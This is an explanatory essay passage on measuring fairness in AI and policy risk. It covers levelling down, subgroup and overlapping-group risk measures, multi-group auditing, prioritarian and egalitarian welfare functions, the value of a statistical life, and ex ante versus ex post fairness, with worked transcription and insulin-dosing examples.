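The largest gap measures only difference, so it rewards the switch. A rule that chose the most accurate system among those with a gap below 3 points would also reward it, because the rule would exclude the Dutch-favoring system. Adding the average risk does not solve the problem if the penalty for differences is too heavy. The Dutch-favoring system has an average risk of 6% and a standard deviation of 2 points across subgroups, so its score is 6 + 2 = 8, which is worse than the 7% its worst groups face. The standard deviation is convex, although Williamson and Menon reject it as non-convex. The axiom it can break is monotonicity, and with five equal groups it does so whenever the score adds more than half a standard deviation to the average.

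A monotonic measure never scores levelling down as an improvement, since raising one group's risk while leaving the others unchanged cannot lower the score. But the score can stay the same. Expected shortfall over the worst 40% gives both systems a score of 7, because the Dutch callers are outside the tail, and the worst-group score ties as well. A developer who trains only on the worst group might end up with either system. Mixing in some of the plain average breaks the tie, because every group then contributes to the score.

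An egalitarian can accept part of the objection. With a penalty of a quarter of a standard deviation, the Dutch-favoring system scores 6.5, of which 0.5 is for inequality. Switching to the even system removes that 0.5 but raises the average by 1, so the switch is better in one respect and worse overall. Some apparent levelling down may also help somebody. If accurately transcribed calls go to the front of a queue for ambulances, better transcription for Dutch callers delays everyone else. In that case, the city should have compared waiting times instead of error rates.

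Monotonicity still allows a risk measure to trade one group's interests against another's. With 1,000 calls in each language, moving from the uneven system to the even one cuts errors in Tigrinya calls from 220 to 70 but raises total errors in the other four languages from 80 to 280. This is not levelling down, because the Tigrinya callers gain, but it adds 50 errors overall. Choosing $\alpha$ amounts to making a moral judgment about whether that gain justifies the additional errors.

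Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell instead propose "levelling up", which sets a minimum standard of performance that a system must meet for every group. In the example, a ceiling of 7% on each group's error rate would admit the Dutch-favoring and even systems and exclude the uneven one. The city could then choose the Dutch-favoring system because its average error rate is lower.

### Overlapping groups

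People belong to many groups at once. Suppose a model errs for 20% of young women and 20% of old men, and never for old women or young men. If the four groups are the same size, the error rate is 10% for women, men, the young and the old, so reporting it separately by sex and by age would show no difference.

Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, designed a training method for such cases. It treats each combination of attributes as a group of its own and penalizes only risks above the average. In its simplest form the score is

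$$\mathcal{R}(L) = E(L) + \kappa\, E[\max(L - E(L),\, 0)], \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1.$$

With $\kappa = 1$, the uneven transcription system scores 6 + 0.2 × 16 = 9.2. The Dutch-favoring system scores 6.8 and the even system 7, so the measure does not reward levelling down. The full method applies a penalty like this at three levels. It first computes a risk for each group with each true label, such as Black women who have public health insurance, then combines the risks of groups that share a label, and finally combines the results across labels.

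Dentcheva and Tian divided people in the Adult data into White, Black and Other, and compared the groups' true positive rates, the share of high earners in each group that the model correctly identified. They divided the lowest rate by the highest, which gives 1 when all groups are equal. This ratio averaged 0.74 over 100 runs for an ordinary linear classifier and 0.88 for the new method. The closest rival fairness method scored only about 0.02 lower than the new method, and the two methods did not differ significantly when the groups were men and women.

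Dentcheva and Tian ran a harder test on public health insurance data, with ten groups defined by sex and race. They trained the models only on Californians and tested them in California and seven other states. The average ratio rose from 0.56 for the ordinary classifier to 0.67. A method that imposes equal rates as a constraint scored 0.53, worse than the ordinary classifier, possibly because it fitted the constraint too closely to small groups in the Californian data.

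Dentcheva and Tian conclude that the gain came with essentially no loss of accuracy, which is true of the average over the eight states. Their accuracy measure, the F1 score, combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true positives found. It rose in five states, including California, but fell in Florida, Georgia and Texas (from 0.67 to 0.64 in Texas), so here too the average obscures who was made worse off. On the insurance data, the improvement came from the penalty on differences between true labels. Changing the strength of the penalty on differences between groups had almost no effect, contrary to what the design would suggest.

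Higher ratios do not show whether levelling down occurred, because a ratio also rises when the best group's rate falls. The new method's higher F1 score on the Adult data makes a general decline unlikely there, but showing who gained would require each group's rates before and after. The monotonicity guarantee applies to the loss minimized in training, not to true positive rates among new people.

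### Testing many groups with limited data

Combining attributes quickly produces more groups than an auditor can test, since $k$ yes-or-no attributes give $2^k$ groups. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) measures each group's gap as the absolute difference between its rate (of errors, for instance) and the average. The paper proves that if the groups are equally large and the auditor samples people at random, reliably distinguishing a largest gap of zero from one of at least $\epsilon$ requires a sample proportional to the number of groups divided by $\epsilon^2$.

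Eighteen binary attributes define 262,144 groups, so a sample of 50,000 people leaves at least four fifths of them empty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that, with a sample of this size, no test for a gap of 10 percentage points can get its error probability down to 45%, which is barely better than a coin toss.

They propose testing the expected shortfall of the gaps instead of the largest gap. If $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ stay fixed, the required sample size grows no faster than the square root of the number of groups. For 20 attributes, that means a factor of about a thousand instead of a million. In the example with 50,000 people and $\alpha = 0.9$, their impossibility proof now applies only above 25 attributes, but they do not show that any test works with as many as 25.

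The saving is possible because an auditor can detect that groups differ without measuring each one. Suppose the auditor picks one of the five languages at random and checks two calls in it. If every language had a 6% error rate, both transcripts would contain a serious error 0.36% of the time. With the uneven system, both do 1% of the time, because two errors together are much more common in Tigrinya. The difference of 0.64 percentage points is the variance of the subgroup risks, which is zero only if all the risks are equal. By checking pairs of calls from many groups, an auditor can therefore detect unequal treatment long before there is enough data to identify the group that suffers from it.

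If auditors can choose whom to test, they can select groups at random and take two people from each. The sample they need then does not depend on the number of groups, provided that no single group has too much weight. It can still be large, since the upper bound is an unknown constant times $1/(\epsilon^4(1-\alpha)^2)$, which equals a million for a gap of 10 points in the worst tenth of groups. Easier cases need far fewer people. In a simulation with 1,024 equally large groups, a fifth of the groups received a favorable outcome 5% of the time and the rest 50%. Testing 100 people in pairs detected the difference almost perfectly.

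As a trade-off, the test can miss a single mistreated group. If one group out of 1,024 has a gap of 50 points and the others are almost equal, the expected shortfall over the worst tenth is only about half a point. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their test may overlook rare groups, though they expect this to be uncommon in practice. Because they use absolute gaps, the measure also rises when a group does unusually well, so making that group worse off (levelling down) improves the result.

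### Unknown and badly drawn groups

Auditors may not know who belongs to which group, because the law forbids asking or people decline to answer. They can instead treat each person as a separate group, which Williamson and Menon include as a special case. The expected shortfall over the worst 20% of individual losses is then an upper limit on the average loss of any group that makes up at least 20% of the population, whoever its members are. For a language model, each prompt could be treated as a separate group in the same way.

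This limit is of little use when each call is scored simply as right or wrong, because the result then depends only on the overall error rate, as it did for the pooled distribution in the dosing example. The uneven system errs on 6% of calls, so errors make up 30% of its worst fifth of calls. For the even system, errors make up 35%. The measure therefore ranks the even system as worse, although the error rate for its worst language is 7%, compared with 22% for the uneven system. The approach needs graded losses, such as the number of minutes by which an error delays an ambulance.

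Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications*, also use no group labels. They calculate upper and lower limits for the whole distribution of losses from a sample, then use these to derive an upper limit on a measure of inequality such as the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient is half the average difference between two randomly chosen people's losses, divided by the average loss. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability whatever the true distribution is. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, however, the Gini coefficient equals one minus the error rate, so a model that makes more errors looks more equal by this measure.

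Even when group labels are available, they may be wrong, and random mistakes make groups look more alike. If two equally large groups have error rates of 2% and 22%, and a fifth of each group is labelled as the other, the recorded rates are 6% and 18%. Dentcheva and Tian tested their method on the Adult data with 20% of the group labels wrong in the training data and all of them correct in the test data. With race as the attribute, the ratio of true positive rates barely changed, from 0.876 to 0.874. With sex, the ratio for the method that imposes equal rates as a constraint fell from 0.94 to 0.90. Random mislabelling is a mild test, however, because real mistakes may be concentrated in the groups that matter most.

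Even with accurate group labels, a risk report can miss who bears the harm if it compares the wrong groups. In deployment D of the dosing system, 50 kidney patients each face a 20% risk of death and nobody else faces any. If kidney disease is equally common in men and women, a report by sex shows a 1% risk for both, so the deployment counts as perfectly fair.

The way an assessor draws the groups can also change a system's score even when the system stays the same. When groups are weighted by population share, merging two of them never raises the score, because it replaces two risks with their average. Reporting Tigrinya and Dutch together lowers the uneven system's worst-group error rate from 22% to 12%. If every group gets equal weight regardless of size, splitting groups can also lower the score. Dividing the speakers of each of the other four languages into men and women makes nine groups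 and reduces Tigrinya's weight from a fifth to a ninth. The expected shortfall over the worst 40% then drops from 12% to about 7.6%.

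## Weighting harm by how badly off people are

The city choosing a transcription system could protect Tigrinya speakers by giving their language a higher weight, but it would have to name the group and justify the weight. It can avoid naming a group by counting a harm for more when the caller is worse off. A badly off Dutch speaker then gets the same extra weight as an equally badly off Tigrinya speaker.

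A loss table doesn't hold enough information for this weighting, because the assessor also has to know how well off people were before the loss. In the river example, the wet year lowers Ana's well-being from 10 to 2 and Ben's from 30 to 28.

### Money and priority

One reason to weight financial losses by income is that money does more for poorer people. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. On that assumption, losing $1,000 lowers the well-being of someone with an income of $20,000 by about 0.051 units (ln 20,000 − ln 19,000) and that of someone with an income of $200,000 by about 0.005, a tenth as much. A utilitarian, who adds up well-being, will therefore count the poorer person's dollars about ten times as heavily, even without any special concern for the poor.

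Prioritarians go further. In a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit stated what he called the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Benefits here are measured in well-being. If one of two people must lose a unit of well-being, a utilitarian is indifferent about which, while a prioritarian would rather it were the better-off one. Parfit compared this to the way an extra dollar adds less well-being the richer its owner is. In the same way, an extra unit of well-being matters less, morally, the better off the person who gets it.

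The diminishing value of money is an empirical generalization with exceptions. Sometimes a resource does more for a person who is already well off, and a utilitarian will then give it to that person. Priority for the worse off is a moral claim and has no such exceptions, although a large enough benefit to the better off can still outweigh a small one to the worse off. An assessor who multiplies the dollar losses of the poor by some factor should know which reason the factor reflects. A factor that reflects only the diminishing value of money includes no moral priority for the worse off, and applying it to losses already measured in well-being counts that diminishing value twice.

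### Summing a concave function of well-being

The standard formula for prioritarianism, as Adler and Treich (2016), in *Consumption, Risk and Prioritarianism*, give it, is

$$W = \sum_i g(u_i),$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s well-being and $g$ is strictly increasing and strictly concave. Because $g$ increases, a gain to anyone is an improvement if nobody loses, so levelling down never looks good. Because $g$ is concave, each further unit adds less than the one before.

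Because the formula is concave, it satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, which utilitarianism does not. Under this principle, transferring well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if none is lost and the recipient does not end up better off than the giver. Such a transfer leaves a plain sum of well-being unchanged.

The most common choice of $g$ is the Atkinson family, which has a single parameter $\gamma$:

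$$g(u) = \frac{u^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma} \quad (\gamma \ne 1), \qquad g(u) = \ln u \quad (\gamma = 1).$$

A small change in someone's well-being gets a weight of $u^{-\gamma}$, where $u$ is their level of well-being. After the flood, Ben is 14 times as well off as Ana. With $\gamma = 0$, an extra unit of well-being counts equally for both, which is utilitarianism. With $\gamma = 1$, an extra unit for Ana counts 14 times as much as one for Ben, and with $\gamma = 2$ it counts 196 times as much. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, only the worst-off person matters.

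### The equally distributed equivalent

Sums of $g$ are hard to interpret, so economists convert them back into well-being. The equally distributed equivalent is the level which, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. For the Atkinson family it is

$$u^* = \left(\frac1n \sum_i u_i^{1-\gamma}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}},$$

and for $\gamma = 1$ it is the geometric mean. The table compares the wet year with the version in which Ana and Ben swap losses, so that Ana loses 2 and Ben loses 8.

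| $\gamma$ | Wet year (Ana 2, Ben 28) | Losses swapped (Ana 8, Ben 22) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 |
| ½ | 11.2 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 11.7 |
| No limit | 2 | 8 |

Before the flood, the equivalent at $\gamma = 1$ was √(10 × 30), or 17.3. The flood destroys ten units of well-being in both versions, but the equivalent falls by 9.8 when Ana bears most of the loss and by 4.1 when Ben does. The formula still satisfies anonymity because it uses people's levels of well-being, not their names.

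The Atkinson index is the share of average well-being lost to inequality, $1 - u^*/\bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average. For the wet year at $\gamma = 1$ it is 0.50, meaning that half the total well-being would be just as good if Ana and Ben shared it equally. The index should not be used as a target on its own. If Ben also fell to 2, the index would drop to zero, its best value, even though the equally distributed equivalent, $u^*$, would fall from 7.5 to 2. An assessor who wants to account for inequality without rewarding levelling down should report the equivalent.

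### Inequality measures and risk measures

Because anonymity corresponds to law invariance, many measures of inequality have a counterpart in finance. The Lorenz curve is the usual way to plot inequality. With people ranked from worst off to best off, it shows the share of the total held by the bottom 10%, 20% and so on. The absolute Lorenz curve instead shows the total amount each of these groups holds, divided by the size of the whole population.

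*Conditional value at risk and related linear programming models for portfolio optimization* (Mansini, Ogryczak and Speranza, 2006) deals with investment returns, where lower numbers are worse. Expected shortfall applied to returns is the average return in the worst share $\beta$ of cases. It equals the height of the absolute Lorenz curve at $\beta$, divided by $\beta$. If five people have well-being of 2, 8, 10, 22 and 28, the bottom 40% have 10 units between them, which is 2 per member of the whole population. Dividing 2 by 0.4 gives 5, the average of 2 and 8.

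Expected shortfall thus depends on one point of the curve, while the Gini coefficient depends on the whole area between the curve and the straight line of equality. Mansini and colleagues show that the mean minus half the average difference between two random draws is a weighted average of expected shortfalls at every level. For the wet year, the mean is 15 and half the average difference is 6.5, so the result is 8.5, which is lower than the mean because of the gap between Ana and Ben.

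Both fields also use the convex order to compare how spread out two distributions are. Cascos and Tarsia (2026), in *Integrated expectile-based measures of inequality*, use it to build inequality indices from another risk measure, the expectile. An expectile is the point at which average deviations above and below it balance when deviations on one side are given more weight. Cascos and Tarsia use expectiles because the Gini index is based on people's ranks and does not directly capture how far apart people are.

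The entropic risk measure has an even closer twin. For a loss $L$ and a parameter $\kappa > 0$ it is

$$\rho(L) = \frac1\kappa \ln E\left[e^{\kappa L}\right].$$

The entropic risk measure is convex but not positively homogeneous, so it is not coherent. If the average runs over people instead of states, the same formula gives the Kolm–Pollak equally distributed equivalent of a harm, which is the loss that would be as bad as the actual losses if everyone bore it. The Kolm index is the gap between this figure and the average loss. It doesn't change when the same amount is added to everyone's loss, whereas the Atkinson index doesn't change when everyone's level rises by the same percentage.

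### Putting harms into a formula for goods

Economists designed the Atkinson index for income, so it is most sensitive to people with low values. *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis* points out that when the index is applied to a harm such as the risk of death, the people with low values are the safest.

In deployment D of the insulin system, 50 patients each run a 20% risk of death and 950 run none. Under the Atkinson formula with $\gamma = ½$, this is equivalent to a 0.05% risk for everyone, which makes D look twenty times safer than deployment A, where everyone runs a 1% risk. Deng and colleagues face the same difficulty when they derive limits on the Atkinson index of a model's losses. With $\gamma = 1$, a single user with zero loss makes the geometric mean zero, and the index rises to its maximum.

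Replacing risks with chances of survival restores the right direction but makes the measured inequality almost disappear. D's patients survive with probability 80% or 100%, and the index at $\gamma = ½$ is about 0.0005, which indicates almost perfect equality. *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups* (Sheriff and Maguire, 2014), a US Environmental Protection Agency working paper, offers a transformation of the Atkinson index for harms and recommends the Kolm–Pollak form as particularly convenient for both harms and goods. With $\kappa = 5$, the Kolm–Pollak form gives equivalent risks of 1% for A, 1.6% for D and 18% for B, in which ten patients are certain to die. Applied to survival, it gives 99%, 98.4% and 82%, so it makes no difference whether outcomes are described as risks or as chances of survival.

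*Why Income Inequality Indexes Do Not Apply to Health Risks* (2012) raises a more basic objection, that such applications are neither logically coherent nor necessarily ethically desirable. The Kolm–Pollak form removes the conflict between risk and survival, but it still treats exposure to one hazard as a person's whole situation. A formula that includes only the 20% risk faced by D's kidney patients gives them no more weight than 50 healthy people at the same risk. To give priority to the worse off, a formula must include people's overall well-being.

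### The value of a statistical life

Government cost-benefit analysis usually values deaths by what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. If someone would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, their value per statistical life (VSL) is $1,000 × 10,000 = $10 million. Because VSL is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, it tends to be higher for rich people, who can pay more.

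Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, compare this method with several social welfare functions. In their one-period model, a person survives with probability $p$ and has wealth $c$. If money left to heirs has no value and death counts as zero, then

$$\mathrm{VSL} = \frac{u(c)}{p\,u'(c)},$$

where $u'(c)$ is the well-being that one more dollar brings. Suppose two people face the same risk, one with $20,000 and the other with $200,000, and let well-being be the logarithm of wealth in thousands of dollars, so that the poorer person has 3.0 units and the richer one 5.3. The same small reduction in risk is then worth the following to each method.

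| Method | Value of protecting the richer person, relative to the poorer |
|---|---|
| VSL | 17.7 |
| Utilitarian sum | 1.8 |
| Prioritarian, $\gamma = ½$, applied to final well-being | 1.3 |
| Prioritarian, $\gamma = 1$, applied to expected well-being | 1.0 |
| Prioritarian, $\gamma = 2$, applied to expected well-being | 0.6 |

A utilitarian favors the richer person somewhat, because that person has more well-being to lose by dying. Using the VSL multiplies this preference by ten, because the richer person also gives up less well-being with each dollar. Under prioritarianism, wealth raises the gain from survival but lowers the person's priority, and either effect can be larger. The balance depends on $g$, on the value of inheritance and on whether priority applies to people's prospects or to their outcomes, a choice that later sections discuss. Adler, Hammitt and Treich conclude that cost-benefit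 analysis and utilitarianism favor the rich, but that basing policy on well-being does not require this.

Agencies almost never let the value of a statistical life vary with wealth. US officials rejected a higher value even for airline passengers, who are relatively well off and would have both paid for the rule and benefited from it. Using a single value stops rich people's lives from counting for more, but a $100 cost still counts the same whoever pays it. Leaving dollars unweighted is also a distributional choice. Adler, Hammitt and Treich show that for small changes, unweighted cost-benefit analysis matches a utilitarian sum in which each person's well-being is weighted in inverse proportion to how much an extra dollar would improve it. With logarithmic utility, someone with ten times the wealth gets ten times the weight.

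The VSL does favor one group that may be badly off, people who already face a high risk of death. In this example, someone with a 20% risk has a VSL 24% higher than an equally wealthy person with a 1% risk. This is because money is worth less to someone who is less likely to live to spend it, not because the VSL gives priority to the badly off.

### Comparing well-being between people

All these formulas assume that an assessor can compare how well off different people are. Adler and Treich call this a "thorny question" and avoid it by giving everyone the same utility function, as most applied work does. The assumption of a shared utility function is false for some people. A wheelchair user may need more money than a neighbor to live equally well, and a measure based on income would then rank the two wrongly.

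The usual reply is that adding up dollars also compares people, because it treats $1,000 as equally important to everyone, and that this assumption is less plausible than logarithmic utility. But this reply doesn't justify everything prioritarians need. They have to compare people's levels of wellbeing as well as the gains and losses that utilitarians compare, and the Atkinson family also needs a scale with a meaningful zero.

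The choice of zero for the scale can change which outcome ranks higher. At $\gamma = 1$, an outcome with Ana and Ben both at 8 is better than the wet-year outcome, with Ana at 2 and Ben at 28, by 8 to 7.5. If the zero were ten units lower, the same lives would be at 18 each and at 12 and 38, and the unequal outcome would be better, by 21.4 to 18. Moving the zero does not change the ranking under the Kolm–Pollak form, but its $\kappa$ depends on the size of the unit.

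Some philosophers doubt that the well-being numbers have enough meaning to support prioritarianism. The claim that a unit of well-being matters less when a person is already well off requires a way of measuring units that does not already reflect how much they matter. In *The Priority View*, McCarthy defends the principle behind prioritarianism but argues that the view fails on ethical and conceptual grounds. An assessor can still check whether a decision stays the same under different reasonable scales. The decision here reverses when the zero point moves, so the formula has not settled it.

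### How much priority

Parfit gave no figure for the strength of priority and left it to judgment. In one of his cases, the ranking depends on $\gamma$. Half the people in a divided world are at 100 and half at 200, and neither half knows of the other. The alternative puts everyone at 145. Someone concerned for the worse off could prefer the alternative, although the average falls from 150. In the Atkinson family, this preference requires a $\gamma$ above about 0.58. At ½, the divided world is equivalent to everyone having 145.7, so it ranks slightly above the alternative.

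Surveys offer one way to choose how much weight to give the worse off. *Preferences for Equality in Environmental Outcomes* asked people to choose between more equality and a better average, and found them much more averse to inequality in health risks than in income. The mean respondent would accept a 22% higher average health risk if everyone shared it equally, but only a 5% lower average income if incomes were equal. A parameter estimated from attitudes to income may therefore give too little weight to equality in a safety decision. Surveys measure what people prefer, but they don't establish whether a regulator should adopt those preferences.

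Another approach is to leave the parameter open and check whether policy decisions are sensitive to its value, as *Quantifying the Efficiency and Equity Implications of Power Plant Air Pollution Control* recommends. The study puts health risks directly into the Atkinson index, which has the drawback described above, but the advice does not depend on that. For the insulin system, the Kolm–Pollak form ranks A ahead of D and D ahead of B at every positive $\kappa$, so people don't have to agree on a value. They have to agree only when a more equal option causes more expected deaths.

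A single fixed $\gamma$ may also be the wrong way to represent aversion to inequality. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) considers a hospital with two patients and one ventilator, which would multiply either patient's utility by the same factor. Suppose it doubles utility, and the patients start at 1 and 10. Giving it to the worse-off patient produces utilities of 2 and 10, and giving it to the other produces 1 and 20. Any $\gamma$ below 1 favors the better-off patient, any $\gamma$ above 1 favors the worse-off one, and $\gamma = 1$ ranks the two outcomes equally. The same would hold if they started at 100 and 1,000. The paper instead proposes welfare functions in which aversion to inequality rises or falls with the levels of utility, so that a planner can give the worse off strong priority when lives are at stake and less when everyone is comfortable.

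### Egalitarian and sufficientarian rivals

Egalitarians think inequality itself is bad, whereas prioritarians care about how badly off people are in absolute terms. Parfit compares the prioritarian view to the effect of altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, explain that a prioritarian ranking of two options does not depend on the well-being of people the choice doesn't affect, while an egalitarian ranking does. Expected shortfall over people is egalitarian in this respect. Suppose two people will end up either at 4 and 10 or at 6 and 7, and two others are unaffected. If the unaffected people are at 5 and 20, the worst-off half averages 4.5 under the first option and 5.5 under the second, so the second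 is better. If both are at 20, the averages are 7 and 6.5, so the first is better. A prioritarian with $\gamma = 1$ prefers 6 and 7 in either case.

An egalitarian will reply that this dependence is desirable, since a person's standing among others is part of what makes inequality objectionable. But independence has a practical advantage, because somebody evaluating the insulin system then needs to know how well off its patients are, but not how well off everyone else in the country is.

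Sufficientarians, following Harry Frankfurt and Roger Crisp, hold that what matters is whether people have enough. Crisp objects that under prioritarianism, small benefits to many comfortable people can outweigh a large loss to someone badly off. For example, with $\gamma = 1$, lowering Ana from 2 to 1 is acceptable if it raises twenty people from 28 to 29. A sufficientarian sets a threshold, say at 5, and lets no benefit above it justify a loss below it.

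The obvious difficulty is where to set the threshold. Adler, Bossert and colleagues suggest treating it like a poverty line, fixed independently of how the population is doing, and openly testing other values. This helps answer the objection that the threshold is arbitrary, but it does less to solve a second problem. If people below the line have absolute priority, a rule that puts Ana at 4.9 instead of 5 is worse than one that denies large benefits to a million people above the line, and small changes in circumstances can cause abrupt changes in policy. One variant avoids these jumps by counting only shortfalls from the threshold, but it ignores everything that happens to people above it.

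*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) turns these theories into fairness rules for groups. Its prioritarian rule maximizes the better-off group's expected utility plus $k$ times the worse-off group's, with $k$ greater than 1. Its sufficientarian rule requires every group's expected utility to exceed a threshold. The city's 7% ceiling on each language's error rate had the same structure, but it applied to errors, not to how well callers' lives were going.

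### AI decision rules with welfare floors

Researchers have begun to build such weights into how AI systems behave. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) studies when a generative AI tool should answer a request immediately and when it should first ask the user what they mean. It scores policies with a family of measures controlled by one parameter. At 0, the score is the utilitarian sum of users' utilities, and at 1 it is their product. As the parameter grows without limit, the score comes to depend only on the worst-off user.

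In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) derive rules that directly limit harm to each person. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pools many people's judgments of which answer is better. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead estimate each person's preferences separately. They measure a person's welfare by how much better the model's choices are for that person than a random choice between the two answers offered. Their rule maximizes total welfare while keeping each person's welfare above a chosen floor.

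In a small example, a system answers two kinds of question for Dana and Eli. Always giving a certain answer to the first kind is worth 5 to Eli and −2 to Dana, and doing so for the second kind is worth 1 to Eli and 0.5 to Dana. Always giving both answers produces the highest total, 4.5, but leaves Eli at 6 and Dana at −1.5. If neither person may fall below zero, the system can keep only a quarter of the effect on the first kind of question, which means giving that answer 62.5% of the time. Dana then gets 0 and Eli 2.25, so the total falls to 2.25.

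Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor always acts like extra weight, because the best rule under the floors also maximizes an ordinary weighted sum. Anyone whose floor is not binding keeps their original weight in that sum. In the example, Dana's welfare counts 2.5 times, because at that weight her loss of 2 on the first kind of question exactly offsets Eli's gain of 5. The designer chooses the floors, which determine the weights. Setting the highest floor that everyone can meet at once gives the maximin rule.

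They tested the approach on 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Under both the utilitarian rule and standard RLHF, some did worse than they would have with random answers. The floors removed all such harm beyond the chosen limit but lowered average welfare, and lowered it more as the limit tightened. Most people's floors did not bind, and the loss came from the floors of a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's. These results rest on a simplified model in which 15 features of an answer describe each person's preferences and the designer knows which questions users will ask. The guarantee does not cover anything that matters to a person but is missing from those features.

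The same method works for groups, with a floor on the group's combined welfare. A group floor is weaker, because large gains to some members can offset losses to others. Individual floors protect people from being made worse off by the system's choices, but they ignore how well off people already are. A floor of zero gives a millionaire the same guarantee as someone who cannot pay the rent, and the extra weight goes to whoever disagrees most with the majority. To give priority to the worse off in Parfit's sense, the designer would have to set higher floors or larger starting weights for people whose lives are going badly. This would require data on their well-being, which a comparison of chatbot answers does not contain.

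## Equal chances of harm

The formulas that give priority to the worse off require one level of well-being for each person, but before anyone knows whether the insulin system will fail, each patient at risk has two possible levels, one if they live and one if they die. The ex ante approach averages each person's possible levels and then gives priority to the people with the lowest averages, so fairness concerns people's prospects. The ex post approach evaluates each possible outcome, including its inequality, and then averages those evaluations. Adler and Sanchirico (2006) warn in *Inequality and Uncertainty* that the name "ex post" is misleading, because both approaches are used to decide before the outcome is known.

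### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The best-known argument against caring how prospects are distributed comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The theorem, which Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, restate, has three premises:

- Each person ranks uncertain options by expected utility, the average of the utilities they might end up with, weighted by probability.
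- Society also ranks uncertain options by the expected value of some utility function of its own.
- Ex ante Pareto: an option is better if it gives every person a better prospect, and two options are equally good if everyone's prospects are equally good under both.

It follows that society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, with fixed weights $a_i$:

$$W = \sum_i a_i\, E[u_i].$$

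Suppose Ana and Ben have the same illness, and the hospital has one dose of the drug that cures it. The person who gets the dose has a utility of 1 and the other has 0. Ex ante Pareto implies that the value of an option to society depends only on the pair of expected utilities. Treating Ana gives the pair (1, 0), treating Ben gives (0, 1), and tossing a fair coin to decide gives (½, ½). By the second premise, a fair gamble between two options is worth exactly the average of their values, so the value of (½, ½) is halfway between the values of the other two pairs. The same reasoning applies to any two options and any probability, so the value to society must be a weighted sum of the expected utilities, plus a constant.

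If Ana and Ben count equally, all three options score the same. Anyone with even a slight preference for equal prospects would rate the coin toss above the average of the other two options, which would contradict the second premise. If survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the unweighted sum is 990 for each of the four deployments of the insulin system.

Utility here is a number that represents someone's preferences between gambles. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that it need not measure well-being. If Ana would rather have a well-being of 5 for certain than an even chance of 0 or 11, she is cautious about gambles with her own well-being, and her utility need not rise in proportion to it. If everyone is similarly cautious, adding up utilities gives some priority to people who end up badly off. But the size of that priority depends on people's attitudes to their own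 risks, not on a view about fairness between them. The sum also ignores how expected utilities are spread across people.

Harsanyi took the theorem to support utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and colleagues recount that many later economists saw it as a dilemma. Anyone who wants more equality than the weighted sum allows must give up either expected utility for society or ex ante Pareto.

### Diamond's coin toss

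Peter Diamond rejected expected utility for society in 1967, with an example like the hospital's single dose. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, lay out the two options much like this:

| | | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Ana | 1 | 0 |
| | Ben | 0 | 1 |
| Give Ana the dose | Ana | 1 | 1 |
| | Ben | 0 | 0 |

Under either option, one person recovers and the other does not. Diamond still thought the toss better, because it gives Ben a chance.

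A defender of Harsanyi can compare the options one column at a time. If the coin lands heads, both options give the same result. If it lands tails, Ben recovers instead of Ana, which is just as good if they count equally. It seems odd to call the toss better when it cannot lead to a better result. But comparing columns does not take into account that Ben's row contains only zeros if Ana gets the dose outright. Bardier and colleagues generalize Diamond's judgment into a principle called preference for randomization. It holds that randomly assigning people to the places in an unequal allocation, so that everyone has the same expectation, is better than imposing that allocation directly.

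Expected utility can accommodate a preference for the coin toss if outcomes include more than who recovers. Losing a fair draw is arguably a different outcome for Ben from being passed over, and a society that counts being passed over as worse can prefer the toss without breaking Harsanyi's second premise. Fleurbaey and colleagues think that this richer description answers Diamond's criticism. However, expected utility then excludes very little, because almost any preference can satisfy it if the assessor may write the reason for the preference into the outcomes. The assessor also has to say how much worse it is to be passed over, which Diamond's example does not settle.

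### Priority for people with the worst prospects

Ex ante prioritarianism gives a definite answer. It applies the strictly concave function $g$ of the last section to each person's expected well-being:

$$W = \sum_i g\big(E[u_i]\big).$$

*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) cites papers by McCarthy from 2006 and 2008 as defenses of the view. The view satisfies ex ante Pareto, because raising anyone's expected well-being raises the sum, but it violates expected utility for society.

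Suppose all 1,000 insulin patients start out equally well off, with a well-being of 1 if they survive and 0 if they die. Let $g$ be the square root. In deployments A and C, every patient has an expected well-being of 0.99, so the score is 1,000 × √0.99. In D, the score is 950 + 50 × √0.8. In B, the ten patients who are certain to die add nothing to the score.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
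| Expected survivors | 990 | 990 | 990 | 990 |
| Ex ante prioritarian score | 995.0 | 990.0 | 995.0 | 994.7 |
| Equal risk for everyone that would be as bad | 1% | 1.99% | 1% | 1.05% |

Any strictly concave $g$ gives the same order, with A and C tied for best and B last. Measures that penalize spread in total deaths, such as expected shortfall, rank B first.

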